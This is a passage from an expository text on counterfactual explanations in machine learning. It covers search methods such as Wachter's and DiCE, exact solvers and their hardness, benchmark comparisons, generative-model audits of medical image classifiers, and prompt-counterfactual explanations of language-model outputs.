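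The search starts from a random x′ with a small λ and follows the gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each feature would affect the sum. It then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. For the refused applicant, with the weighted distance and a target score of zero, the best choice at λ = 0.5 is to change nothing. At λ = 1, it is to raise income by £10,000, which leaves the score at −0.5. The increase is £19,000 at λ = 10 and £19,900 at λ = 100. The score approaches zero but never reaches it, so the target has to be slightly past the threshold, or the answer will fall just short of flipping the decision.

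With a complicated model, the search can stop at a local minimum, a point from which every small step gives a worse result even though a better one exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues restart the search from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

One test of the method used the network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. The search looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain straight-line distance, it made large changes to earlier grades, because grades span only a few points and exam scores span dozens. One result had a grade average of −1.6. With the weighted distance, the five students in the example kept their grades and needed only a different exam score and, in two cases, a different race.

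The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, and the search at first returned meaningless values such as 0.3. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the answer that needed the smaller change. For both black students, the answer was that they would have had an average prediction if they had scored higher on the exam and been white. None of the white students' answers mentioned race. The same network made all the predictions, so an explanation that leaves race out is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

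### Several answers at once

The nearest change may be of little use to someone who can save more but can't earn more. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for a set of k changed inputs, c₁ to cₖ, by minimising

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first two terms again penalise missing the target, y, and moving far from the original. The third rewards variety. K is a grid with an entry for every pair of answers, 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), and det(K) is its determinant. For two answers, the determinant is 1 minus the square of the entry that compares them. Identical answers have a distance of 0, so that entry is 1 and the determinant is 0. DiCE's distance is the average change across the numerical features, measured in typical spreads. The applicant's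 income answer and savings answer are 3 apart, which gives an entry of 1/4 and a determinant of about 0.94.

DiCE also uses a different penalty, called a hinge loss, which drops to zero once the model's raw score clears a fixed margin. A squared penalty with a target probability of 1 keeps pushing the input past the boundary long after the decision has flipped. After the search, an optional step returns numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as the decision stays flipped.

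Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about income, loans, credit risk and reoffending. Nearly all its answers were valid and distinct, even when they requested ten at a time. The next best method restarted the search from random points, and on the reoffending data most of its ten answers were duplicates or did not flip the decision. But because DiCE's answers were more varied, they were also further from the original input.

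A set of counterfactuals can also roughly show how the model behaves near the original input. Mothilal and colleagues built a very simple classifier from the original input and at most ten counterfactuals, giving each new input the label of the nearest example. It approximated the model about as well as LIME, which fits a linear approximation around one input, although LIME used 5,000 samples.

### Searching without gradients

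Gradients don't help with a decision tree, which sorts inputs by whether their features exceed certain thresholds. Its output stays flat and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An outsider also can't compute gradients for a model that returns only its decisions.

*RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) describes several alternatives. Some methods try random changes, or use an evolutionary algorithm to combine the more promising ones, until an input crosses the boundary. This works with any model, but it may take many queries and can't guarantee that the change found is the smallest. Other methods start from people in the training data who got the desired decision and move the applicant towards them. This avoids impossible applicants, but it works badly where the data contain few similar people. Another approach fits a simple model to the outputs around the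 applicant and searches that instead, which fails if the simple model is a poor match. Some methods search through the coordinates of a generative model.

For text, removing words is often enough to flip a decision. A classifier's vocabulary may contain a million words, but the search needs to consider only those in the document. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains that when the classifier is linear, one can rank the words by their weight times their value in the document and remove them from the top. Suppose a web page scores 9, the threshold for "adult content" is 5, and its five words contribute 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Removing the top word leaves 6, and removing the next leaves 4, which flips the label. At least two words must be removed, because removing any single word leaves a score of 6 or more.

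In other models the effect of one word can depend on the rest, so ranking the words once is not enough. Martens and Provost's method, which Fernández-Loría and colleagues extended to other kinds of data, keeps a list of word sets to remove. At each step it takes the set whose removal lowers the score most. If removing that set does not flip the label, the method tries adding each remaining word to it. If the label flips, the method checks whether removing only part of the set would be enough. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) proposed two variants, LIME-C and SHAP-C, which combine the search with the importance weights from LIME and SHAP.

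The result is irreducible, meaning that no smaller part of the set would flip the decision, but it need not be the smallest set possible. On the web page above, removing the words worth 2, 2 and 1 also brings the score down to 4. That flip needs all three words, although removing a different pair would be enough. Many other tools don't produce irreducible sets. Zhu and You (2026), in *xai-cola*, found the output of most generators highly redundant and built a library that removes unnecessary changes while preserving the flip.

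Outside text, the meaning of removing evidence is less obvious. Fernández-Loría and colleagues replace a feature with a value chosen in advance, such as the average. For a suspicious card payment abroad, the replacement could be the cardholder's home country. The choice of value affects the explanation. Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 60 and savings of 12. Giving the refused applicant the average income raises the score to −0.5, and giving them the average savings raises it to −0.3. The applicant is approved only if both are replaced, so the explanation includes both, even though a larger increase in savings alone would have been enough.

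### Features that cannot change

A search may suggest a change that nobody can make, such as becoming younger. The simplest remedy is to hold such features fixed during the search. DiCE lets users list the features that may change and set a permitted range for each. Fernández-Loría and colleagues assign a cost to each change, which can be infinite. If a system warns a man that he is at high risk of a heart attack, an infinite cost for changing his sex steers the search towards his daily habits. Some features can change in only one direction, which a search can enforce with an inequality such as "new age ≥ current age".

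Restricting features one at a time does not rule out impossible combinations. Mothilal and colleagues note that a search might suggest a higher degree and a lower age. They propose a filter to discard answers that contradict known causal relationships, for example that getting a degree takes time.

Constraints can make the smallest change larger, or leave none at all. If the refused applicant's income is fixed, the only way to get approval is to save another £10,000. If their savings also can't exceed £12,000, no permitted change will flip the decision.

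Constraints on which features the search may change can also hide evidence of bias. In one case from the reoffending data, DiCE found that the model would have granted a defendant bail if the defendant had been Caucasian. This is useless as advice, but Mothilal and colleagues point out that it raises questions about racial bias in the model. The search could not have returned that answer if it had held race fixed, so an auditor looking for discrimination should let the search change features that an applicant would want fixed.

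### Proving that nothing smaller works

Anyone can check a flip found by one of these searches by running the model, but it is much harder to check that no smaller change would work. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, cite experiments in which heuristic searches recommended changes more than ten times as large as necessary. They add that such errors may affect applicants unequally, with one getting a nearly minimal recommendation and another a needlessly demanding one.

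For the two-feature lender, £20,000 more income, which is one spread, is the smallest change that works under the weighted distance. One spread of income adds 1 to the score and one spread of savings adds only 0.2, so any change totalling less than one spread leaves the score below zero.

Khouna and colleagues find the smallest change for tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. Suppose the trees in an ensemble compare income only with 40, 55 and 70, and savings only with 8 and 12. Incomes of 56 and 69 then lead down the same branches. The thresholds create four ranges of income and three of savings, so applicants fall into only 12 groups, and everyone in a group gets the same decision. One could find the point in each group nearest to a rejected applicant and pick the closest one that gets approval.

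Listing every combination soon becomes impossible. One of the datasets in the study, on spam, has 57 numerical features. With ten thresholds for each, the number of combinations would have 60 digits. Khouna and colleagues therefore use constraint programming, in which a solver repeatedly rules out large groups of combinations at once. Their program, CPCF, has one variable for the range that each feature falls into and others for the leaf, or end of a branch, that each tree reaches. It requires that

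- each tree reaches exactly one leaf,
- the features satisfy every comparison on the way to that leaf, and
- the desired class outscores all the others by a small margin.

The solver then minimises the total penalty for moving the features into their new ranges. Further constraints can keep some features fixed, let others change in only one direction, and require the changed input to be plausible. CPCF can enforce plausibility with a second set of trees trained to spot unusual inputs. If the solver runs to completion, it has proved that no change with a lower total penalty satisfies all the constraints.

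Among other exact methods, integer programming encodes the problem as linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, while logic solvers encode it as statements that are true or false. MACE, which takes the logic approach, solves a series of yes-or-no problems, such as whether any input within a given distance gets the desired decision. A variant called MaxSAT requires the decision to flip and looks for the smallest change that flips it.

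Khouna and colleagues compared these approaches on ten datasets and three types of ensemble. Constraint programming did best overall. MaxSAT was particularly good for forests in which each tree casts a single vote, and integer programming was competitive when trees gave graded scores and features had a moderate number of thresholds. Even an exact answer is the smallest change only under the chosen distance. If the lender's solver had minimized the plain sum of changes, the provably smallest change would have been to savings.

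### How hard the search can get

The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes the search as straightforward for linear models and challenging for deep networks and large tree ensembles. Complexity theory makes this more precise. A problem counts as tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers can be checked in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and an NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem that is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would prove that P, the class of tractable yes-or-no problems, equals NP, which most researchers believe is false.

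*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results on how hard these explanations are to compute. Most of the results concern yes-or-no features. They cover two versions of a semifactual, the smallest sufficient reason and the largest change that leaves the decision as it was.

| Model | Smallest flip | Smallest sufficient reason | Largest change without a flip |
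|---|---|---|---|
| Single linear classifier | tractable | tractable | tractable |
| Decision diagram (a tree whose branches can rejoin) | tractable | NP-complete | tractable |
| Neural network with ReLU units, a standard type | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of decision diagrams | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | no result listed |

Finding a sufficient reason can fall in Σ₂ᵖ, a class that researchers believe is harder than NP, because even checking a sufficient reason is difficult. Running the model once confirms that a change flips the decision, but confirming a sufficient reason requires showing that no combination of values for the remaining features would flip it.

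Finding the smallest flip is also tractable for a single decision tree, since one can compute the nearest input that reaches each leaf. For ensembles of trees it is NP-hard. A hundred trees with ten leaves each have 10¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, most of which no input can reach. The problem becomes NP-complete even for a linear classifier if a neural network is used to check whether the changed input is plausible.

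Even a change that is nearly the smallest can be hard to find. According to an earlier result on ReLU networks, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a change within a factor of about ln n of the smallest, where n is the number of neurons, unless P = NP. For 1,000 neurons, that factor is about 7.

Artelt and colleagues proved that, for Wachter's objective with λ fixed and yes-or-no features, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor of 2ⁿ of the best possible unless P = NP, where n is the size of the model. The same holds with any polynomial in n as the exponent. The theorems cover ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, ensembles of trees, and nearest-neighbour models, which classify an input by the most similar cases in the data. They rule out only a guarantee for all cases, and because the value is the sum of the penalty and the distance, a poor value doesn't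 necessarily mean a large change.

The proofs start from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true. They translate the formula into a model, so that an algorithm with such a guarantee would also solve 3-SAT. The theorems assume only that P ≠ NP, which remains open. This assumption does not imply that an exact search must take exponential time in the worst case, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still not run in polynomial time.

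These are worst-case results, and solvers such as CPCF do find exact answers for many real ensembles. The theory also barely covers continuous features such as income. For many gradient methods, nobody knows how close the answers are to the smallest change. Artelt and colleagues suggest that explanations with reasonable properties are often good enough, but that some types of model may be unsuitable where an application requires the best explanation. That distinction seems sensible, because an applicant can still use a change that is slightly too large, but a lender needs proof to call it "the least you would have needed".

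### How the methods compare

Ahmed and colleagues tested their 27 methods on four datasets. Each test used up to 50 people who had received an unfavourable prediction. The table shows some results for COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending among US defendants. The neural network was small, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units.

| Method | How it searches | Flips found, linear model | Flips found, neural network | Average distance, neural network | Total seconds, neural network |
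|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | gradient | 100% | 74% | 0.07 | 40 |
| DiCE | gradient, with variety | 100% | 100% | 0.44 | 255 |
| GS | random samples | 100% | 100% | 0.39 | 1.4 |
| FACE | paths through real cases | 96% | 84% | 0.07 | 1.3 |
| LARR | local linear approximation | 100% | 0% | none | 0.6 |

Wachter's method and FACE appear to find much smaller changes than the others, but each average includes only the people for whom the method succeeded, so a method that fails on the hard cases can look better than one that solves them. The success rate also drops from the linear model to the network, so a method tested only on linear models would look far more reliable than it is. On a second dataset, about credit, Wachter's method again succeeded for everyone with the linear model, but for only 70% with the network.

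*CEL*, published in July 2026, compared 14 methods on 18 datasets, and no method was best on every measure. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which use statistical models of the data, combined nearly perfect validity with high plausibility. CADEX, a gradient method, made the smallest changes, but these were less plausible. DiCE changed the fewest features. Running times ranged from under a second for Wachter's method to over 470 seconds for CEGP.

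The benchmark also included methods that look for a single change that works for everyone. One of these, AReS, worked for only 17% of people in census data about income. GLANCE, which can give different subgroups different changes, was about as valid as the methods that treat each person separately.

Since no method is best, one option is to use several. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes a procedure that pools the answers from a number of methods and discards any that another answer matches or beats on every criterion. It then picks the remaining answer nearest to an imaginary ideal with the best value on each criterion. If the criteria were the three distances in the lender example, the first step would discard none of the applicant's three options, since each is the smallest by one of those distances. The second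 step would decide between them, but which option is nearest to the ideal again depends on how one measures distance.

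## What hidden variables do flipped images expose?

The searches described so far change features that already have names, such as income. A photograph has only pixels, and a single pixel means almost nothing. An image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 colour values. A search for the smallest change across all of them usually finds a faint pattern of specks that flips the label but has no meaning to a person. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Swapping in a real photograph from the other class would also flip the label, but it would change everything at once.

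Many tools draw a heatmap instead, which highlights the regions of the image that most influenced the output. A heatmap can show that a cat's eye mattered, but not whether its size, colour or shape did. It also fails for properties that have no location, such as lighting.

The latent coordinates of a generative model are better conditions to negate, since changing one of them might open a cat's mouth or darken a mole. An explanation tool first encodes the photograph by finding coordinates that reproduce it. It then changes those coordinates until the classifier's label flips, and decodes the result into a new picture. A person compares the two pictures and says what changed. The "before" picture should also come from the generator, because otherwise any detail the generator loses would look like part of the change.

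### A generator trained to explain one classifier

Oran Lang and colleagues at Google introduced the best-known tool of this kind, StylEx, in *Explaining in Style* (2021). It builds on StyleGAN2, an image generator trained against a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. StyleGAN2 has a set of internal coordinates called StyleSpace, many of which each control a single visible property.

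A generator trained in the usual way, without the classifier, may never learn the details that the classifier uses. When the team trained StyleGAN2 this way on photographs of retinas, the classifier labeled all the generated images healthy, so changing the generator's coordinates could not show what makes a retina look diseased.

StylEx therefore brings the classifier into the training. For each training image x, an encoder produces a code, and StylEx appends the classifier's own output for x to that code. Simple linear formulas turn the result into StyleSpace coordinates, from which the generator draws a copy, x′. Training minimises the sum

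L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

The first term falls as the copies become harder to tell from real images, and the second keeps the generator's response to small movements smooth. L_rec measures how far the copy is from the original. The last term, L_cls, is the gap between the classifier's probabilities for the copy and the original. If the copy of a diseased retina lacks the damage, the classifier's output changes and L_cls rises, so the generator has to learn to draw the damage.

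A procedure called AttFind then ranks the coordinates. To find out what pushes a cat-or-dog classifier towards "dog", it starts with images that the classifier labels "cat" and proceeds as follows:

1. It moves each coordinate up and down in every image and records the change in the "dog" score.
2. It discards coordinates that raise the average score in both directions.
3. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
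4. It sets aside the images on which that change had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest.

Because of the last step, the second coordinate on the list is the one that best explains the images the first could not. For cats and dogs, the top coordinates included eye shape, ear shape and whether the mouth was open.

For a single image, StylEx can also add changes one at a time until the label flips. In one leaf image that the classifier had labelled "sick", three changes had little effect separately but flipped the label together.

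The table gives the share of 1,000 images whose label flipped when StylEx changed at most ten coordinates.

| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | Generator trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age of a face | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender of a face | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
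| Retinal disease | 0% | 100% |

Including the classifier made almost no difference for faces, where the relevant properties are large and any good generator learns them. It mattered most for retinas, wild cats and leaves. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates was rarely enough to flip an image, and flipping 94% of those images required changing 40 coordinates.

### Steering a diffusion model

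Newer methods often use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. To create a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes it over many small steps. To create a counterfactual, it starts with the original photograph plus enough noise to obscure the details but keep the layout. At each noise-removal step, the program calculates which small change to the pixels would raise the classifier's score for the target class, and adds some of that change. Another adjustment usually pulls the picture back towards the original.

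The denoising tends to remove the specks of an adversarial example, so a change that survives is more likely to be something a person can see. The classifier learned from clean photographs, but the half-finished pictures are noisy, so some methods estimate the finished picture at every step and give the classifier that estimate. Stronger steering flips more labels but can make the pictures less realistic.

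*Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models* tested its generated images on eye specialists, who could hardly distinguish them from real scans and found clinically meaningful information in them. But a realistic image doesn't identify the variable behind the classifier's decision. A steered diffusion model changes whatever helps flip the decision, all at once, and it has no ranked list of coordinates like StylEx's, so the viewer has to separate the changes by eye.

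One way around this is to start from a variable that is already named. *Neuro-Geometric Graph Transformers with Differentiable Radiographic Geometry for Spinal X-Ray Image Analysis* describes a diffusion model that takes as input a requested change in the shape of the vertebrae and discs. The classifier's disease scores rose steadily with the severity of the abnormality. This method can precisely test whether a suspected variable affects the classifier, but it can't find a variable that nobody thought to measure.

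### Adding attributes and sorting factors

Pertinent negatives, the absent features whose presence would flip a label, were easy to define for white digits on a black background. Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations*, extended them to colour photographs by adding attributes instead of brightness. Each attribute, such as black hair or high cheekbones, has a function gᵢ that gives a higher value the more clearly it is present. An "addition" may raise these values but should never lower them. The search minimises

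γ Σ max{gᵢ(x₀) − gᵢ(D(z)), 0} + β‖g(D(z))‖₁ − c · min{m, κ} + η‖x₀ − D(z)‖₂² + ν‖z₀ − z‖₂²

Here x₀ is the original image, z₀ its latent coordinates, and D(z) the image the generator produces from new coordinates z. The first term penalises removing any attribute, and the second favours adding as few as possible. The third works as in the search on digits, where m is the best rival class's lead over the original class and κ is the margin. The last two terms keep the new image close to the original in pixels and in latent coordinates.

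For celebrity faces, the attributes came from classifiers trained on labelled examples, so every possible addition had a name before the search began. The explanation can therefore include only attributes on the list, and any mistakes the classifiers make carry over into it. For skin lesions there were no labels, so Luss and colleagues used latent coordinates whose meaning people could recognise and chose which direction counted as adding something, for example from light to dark. If they had chosen the opposite direction, making a lesion lighter would have counted as an addition.

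O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, let the generator learn its own factors but sorted them into two groups. One group, α, should affect the classifier's output, Y. The other, β, covers everything else needed to draw realistic images. Training maximises

I(α; Y) + λ · D

where D measures how closely the generated images match the real data and λ sets its weight. I(α; Y) is the mutual information, or how much knowing α reduces uncertainty about the output. Mutual information normally measures only correlation. In this model the factors are independent of each other by design, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues proved that it then equals a measure of causal influence. They warn that this causal reading depends on their modelling assumptions.

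They tried the method on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, with one factor in α and seven in β. Moving the α factor opened or closed the loops that distinguish the two digits and changed the label. The β factors altered the slant or thickness of the strokes without changing the label. A heatmap can't separate a loop from its thickness, since both occupy the same pixels. On pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, randomising an α factor made the classifier much less accurate, while randomising a β factor had a negligible effect.

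### What dermatologists found in flipped skin images

Digits and pets are useful for testing a method because people already know what to look for. In medicine, the relevant variables can be unknown. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. Two came from public smartphone apps.

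The study's preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, describes ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two kinds of image. The images were ordinary clinical photographs and close-ups taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. From each starting image, a generator produced one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Comparing these two versions with each other guards against mistaking a change that the generator makes to every image for one that affects the classifier's output.

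The team also changed an existing training method that could introduce irrelevant differences. In the original method, the discriminator compared each generated picture with real images that had received the same score. If high-scoring images often contained rulers, for example, the generator might have added a ruler even if rulers did not affect the classifier. The new discriminator compared generated pictures with real images of every score.

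Two dermatologists independently judged pairs made from 100 dermatoscope images and 92 clinical photographs, without knowing which version was which. They described the differences in the first 100 pairs in their own words. The team turned these descriptions into a list of terms for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could still add to it.

The most common difference was in the pigment of the lesion itself, which makes medical sense. In most pairs, the pigment was darker in one version, usually the malignant one. The exception was ModelDerm, an academic classifier trained only on clinical photographs, when the team ran it on dermatoscope images. Three classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks in dermatoscope images, and several to the number of colours in the lesion. Dermatologists use both features.

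Other differences lay outside the lesion. Hair on the surrounding skin usually pushed the classifiers towards a benign prediction for dermatoscope images. One app, Scanoma, labelled a harmless lesion as melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves. DeGrave and colleagues don't dismiss all such cues, since nearby brown spots may reflect past sun exposure, a risk factor. Lighting and colour balance also affected many of the classifiers, but the researchers found no similar justification for this.

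Colour was also the only property they could edit separately. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images and reran the classifiers. Making the images pinker lowered the malignancy scores from DeepDerm, a reproduction of a famous academic model, and raised those from Scanoma, as the pairs had suggested. This is much stronger evidence than the pairs alone, because the edit changed only colour.

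The skin around the lesion was often darker in the malignant version of an image, especially for a classifier trained only on images of light skin. This could mean that the classifier responds to skin tone, lighting or camera settings, but it is unclear which, and the generators may have mixed them together. Any of these would be worrying, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

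### Eyeliner, X-ray machines and a missing group of patients

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks involving retinas, the outside of the eye and chest X-rays. For each classifier, they moved coordinates by four standard deviations in 1,000 images and kept roughly ten coordinates that often changed the prediction by more than 0.15. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and machine-learning engineers discussed some of these coordinates. The table lists some of the findings.

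| Prediction | Change that raised its score | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Cloudy spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| Smoker | Wider retinal veins | Known association |
| High blood pressure | Narrower retinal arteries | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Probable shortcut through sex and age |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Different exposure | Probable shortcut through the type of X-ray |
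| High blood sugar | Paler edge of the eyelid | Possibly gland disease, untested |
| Male sex, from the retina | More visible vessels behind the retina | Unexplained, and contrary to earlier research |

The eyeliner finding can be checked against another of the classifier's predictions. Lang and colleagues had also trained it to predict sex, and they found that the eyeliner coordinate raised its score for "female" too. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the classifier probably used eyeliner as a stand-in for sex.

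For chest X-rays, the panel suspected that the hidden variable was the use of portable machines. Staff use these at the bedside of patients who are too ill to stand, and their images vary more in exposure. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. Its results section describes the suspicious images as overexposed and darker, while its abstract cites underexposure.

A thicker corneal arcus, a ring at the edge of the cornea that becomes more common with age, also lowered the predicted chance of high blood sugar. This was puzzling at first because blood sugar tends to rise with age. The hidden variable was a referral rule, which the photographs could not show directly. They came from a screening programme for people with diabetes that refers patients with serious eye disease elsewhere, so the older patients who remain tend to be healthier. The team's plots of blood sugar and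 eye disease by age supported this explanation.

The panel couldn't settle every case. A classifier trained to predict patients' race from chest X-rays gave a lower score for "Black" when the collarbones sat higher in the image. Portable X-ray machines tend to produce that position. The panel had expected portable images to be more common among Black patients, who are hospitalised more often, but in this dataset they made up 69% of Black patients' images and 76% of White patients' images. That difference may explain the result, but the panel called for further investigation.

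### How much of the classifier the named variables explain

A list of exposed variables doesn't show how much of the classifier's behaviour those variables explain. Gadgil, DeGrave and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Discovering mechanisms underlying medical AI prediction of protected attributes*, for classifiers that predict a patient's sex from a close-up of a skin lesion. On images from hospitals that had supplied no training data, these classifiers scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

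The team compared clusters of similar images and 1,000 pairs of generated pictures, each with one picture the classifier called female and one it called male. The candidate hidden variables included hair, redness, rulers, stickers and the gel used with some dermatoscopes. The team then reweighted the test images so that each candidate was equally common in both sexes, and measured how far the score fell. Together with age, the candidates accounted for about 44% of the classifiers' advantage over guessing, a fall from 0.78 to about 0.66. Hair alone accounted for 37%.

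More than half of the advantage therefore remained unexplained, even though a dermatologist had confirmed the list. The 44% may also overstate how much the listed variables explain, because balancing the images for hair partly balances anything correlated with hair. It is also weak evidence about variables that are rare in the test data. Only two test images contained stickers, so stickers explained almost nothing there, regardless of what the classifiers had learned about them.

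### From a changed picture to a named variable

Every audit of this kind depends on people recognising what changed. In a user study of StylEx, participants watched animations of one coordinate and described the most prominent change in one to four words. All participants used the word "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier. At least one word appeared in everyone's description for all but one of the coordinates, compared with fewer than half of the coordinates chosen by an earlier method.

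Those participants were looking at faces and pets. In medical images, Lang and colleagues report changes that experts could see but couldn't describe or make sense of. One expert in each field had also chosen which coordinates to show the panel, partly by how clear and plausible they looked, so the findings discussed overrepresent variables that are easy to name. DeGrave and colleagues note a similar bias in their counts. Dermatologists can miss a subtle change that has a large effect on the classifier, so the variable reported most often may not be the most influential.

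Even when everyone agrees on a name for a coordinate, it may mix in something else, like the reading glasses that came with the wrinkles in the "retired" portraits. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues give a simple mathematical case in which the mixing depends on λ, a setting of the explanation tool. Their classifier says "yes" only if two independent quantities are both high. When λ is small, both learned factors point in roughly the same direction and raise the two quantities together. As λ grows, the factors move apart until they are nearly at right angles. A person would therefore describe the classifier's hidden variables differently depending on λ, even though the classifier is the same.

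Editing only the suspected variable would directly test whether it affects the classifier's decision, but DeGrave and colleagues point out that no existing technique could make such edits reliably for most of their findings, such as irregular pigment networks. Until one can, the name a person gives to the difference between two pictures is a hypothesis about what the classifier uses.

The generator also limits which variables can be found, because it can't draw a feature it never learned, as the all-healthy retinas showed. Training it with the classifier only partly solves this. StyleGAN works well for standardised images such as chest X-rays, but Lang and colleagues say it can perform poorly on photographs whose backgrounds and camera angles vary widely. The search for flipped images can also fail. In the study of patients' sex, about 60% of the random starting points produced no usable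 pair within the ten steps allowed, so the list of variables came from the rest. A property's absence from the flipped images is therefore weak evidence that the classifier doesn't use it.

### Latent conditions that guarantee a label

A flipped image shows one change that would have been enough to produce a different label. Some recent work instead looks for sufficient reasons for the actual label, in classifiers called prototype networks. A prototype network stores typical parts of its training images, called prototypes, and classifies a new image by its similarity to them. The usual explanation for a label is the set of prototypes that contributed most, for example "this is a sparrow because its cap and wing look like these".

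That explanation can mislead. Suppose a network has two sparrow prototypes, a cap and a wing, and two finch prototypes, a beak and a tail. It scores an image's similarity to each prototype from 0 to 1, and the class with the higher total wins. An image scores 0.9 for the cap, 0.8 for the wing, 0.2 for the beak and 0.1 for the tail, so "sparrow" wins by 1.7 to 0.3. But an image with the same cap and wing scores could also score 1.0 for the beak and 0.9 for the tail. The network would label that image "finch", by 1.9 to 1.7, so the cap and wing scores aren't sufficient for the label "sparrow".

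*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) rules this out by defining an explanation as a set of latent features whose values guarantee the label for every image that shares them. In the example, the cap, the wing and the low score for the beak form a minimal set. They guarantee a sparrow total of at least 1.7 and a finch total of at most 1.2. The explanation has to include something the image lacks, which the usual display of the best-matching prototypes leaves out.

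Guarantees of this kind also exist for pixels, but they are NP-hard to compute, and the resulting sets of pixels are hard to interpret. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends the latent version to newer prototype networks, which change or add to parts of the original design, such as how it measures similarity. In both papers, the guarantee starts from the network's internal representation of the image, so it can't establish that the "cap" prototype responds to a bird's cap rather than to the leaves behind its head. Someone still has to check the name by editing pictures.

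## What do edited prompts reveal about a language model?

Researchers need a generator that can draw a changed version of a photograph to show what a classifier responds to in it. A prompt is easier to change because its conditions are already words, and anyone can delete a few and run the model again. The output is the difficult part, because a language model that writes a story returns several paragraphs instead of "approve" or "refuse". The model also usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates, so two runs of the same prompt almost always differ. A change in the text after an edit is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the edit mattered.

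Researchers define a behaviour, such as "the story is gloomy" or "the answer contains this error", and measure how often it occurs over many runs. A flip is then a shift in that rate.

In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) gave GPT-2, an early language model, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". They ran it 100 times and had a classifier score the sentiment of each story. Most stories were negative, but some were positive. When they removed "horrible", the average score rose above zero, although GPT-2 still wrote many gloomy stories. So "horrible" explains why the average was negative. Someone who wanted gloomy stories to be very rare would need a different explanation, and there may not be one.

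### Searching a prompt for the words responsible

Goethals and colleagues treat the language model and the classifier of its output as a single system, which makes it possible to search for counterfactuals much as Martens and Provost did with web pages. The user chooses a score (such as the share of toxic outputs), a threshold, and the pieces of the prompt to test, which can be words or whole sentences. The search then works as follows:

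1. It runs the original prompt several times and continues only if the score is above the threshold.
2. It replaces each piece in turn with underscores and reruns the prompt. Any piece whose removal brings the score below the threshold is an explanation.
3. It combines the remaining pieces into sets and tests these, smallest first, skipping any set that contains an explanation already found.

The search stops after five explanations or 60 seconds. Goethals and colleagues tried it on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, and then tested with OLMo whether the explanations were useful.

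| Behaviour | Follow-up test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning news stories written from headlines | 100 new headlines rich in the words that explanations named, against 100 random ones | 49.8% against 38.3% right-leaning |
| The same | The same 100 headlines with those words replaced by synonyms | 31.4% right-leaning |
| Toxic text | New prompts built from words in the explanations, against words from the most toxic prompts | 3.0% against 2.3% toxic |
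| Negative stories | Paraphrasing the sentences in the explanations, against random sentences | Negativity down from 0.39 to 0.28, against 0.31 |

The results on political leaning are the most convincing, because the words predicted the model's behaviour on headlines that the search had not used. The other two differences are small compared with the spread of the results. In the last test, almost a third of the randomly chosen sentences were also in the explanations, which made it harder for the explanations to outperform the random sentences.

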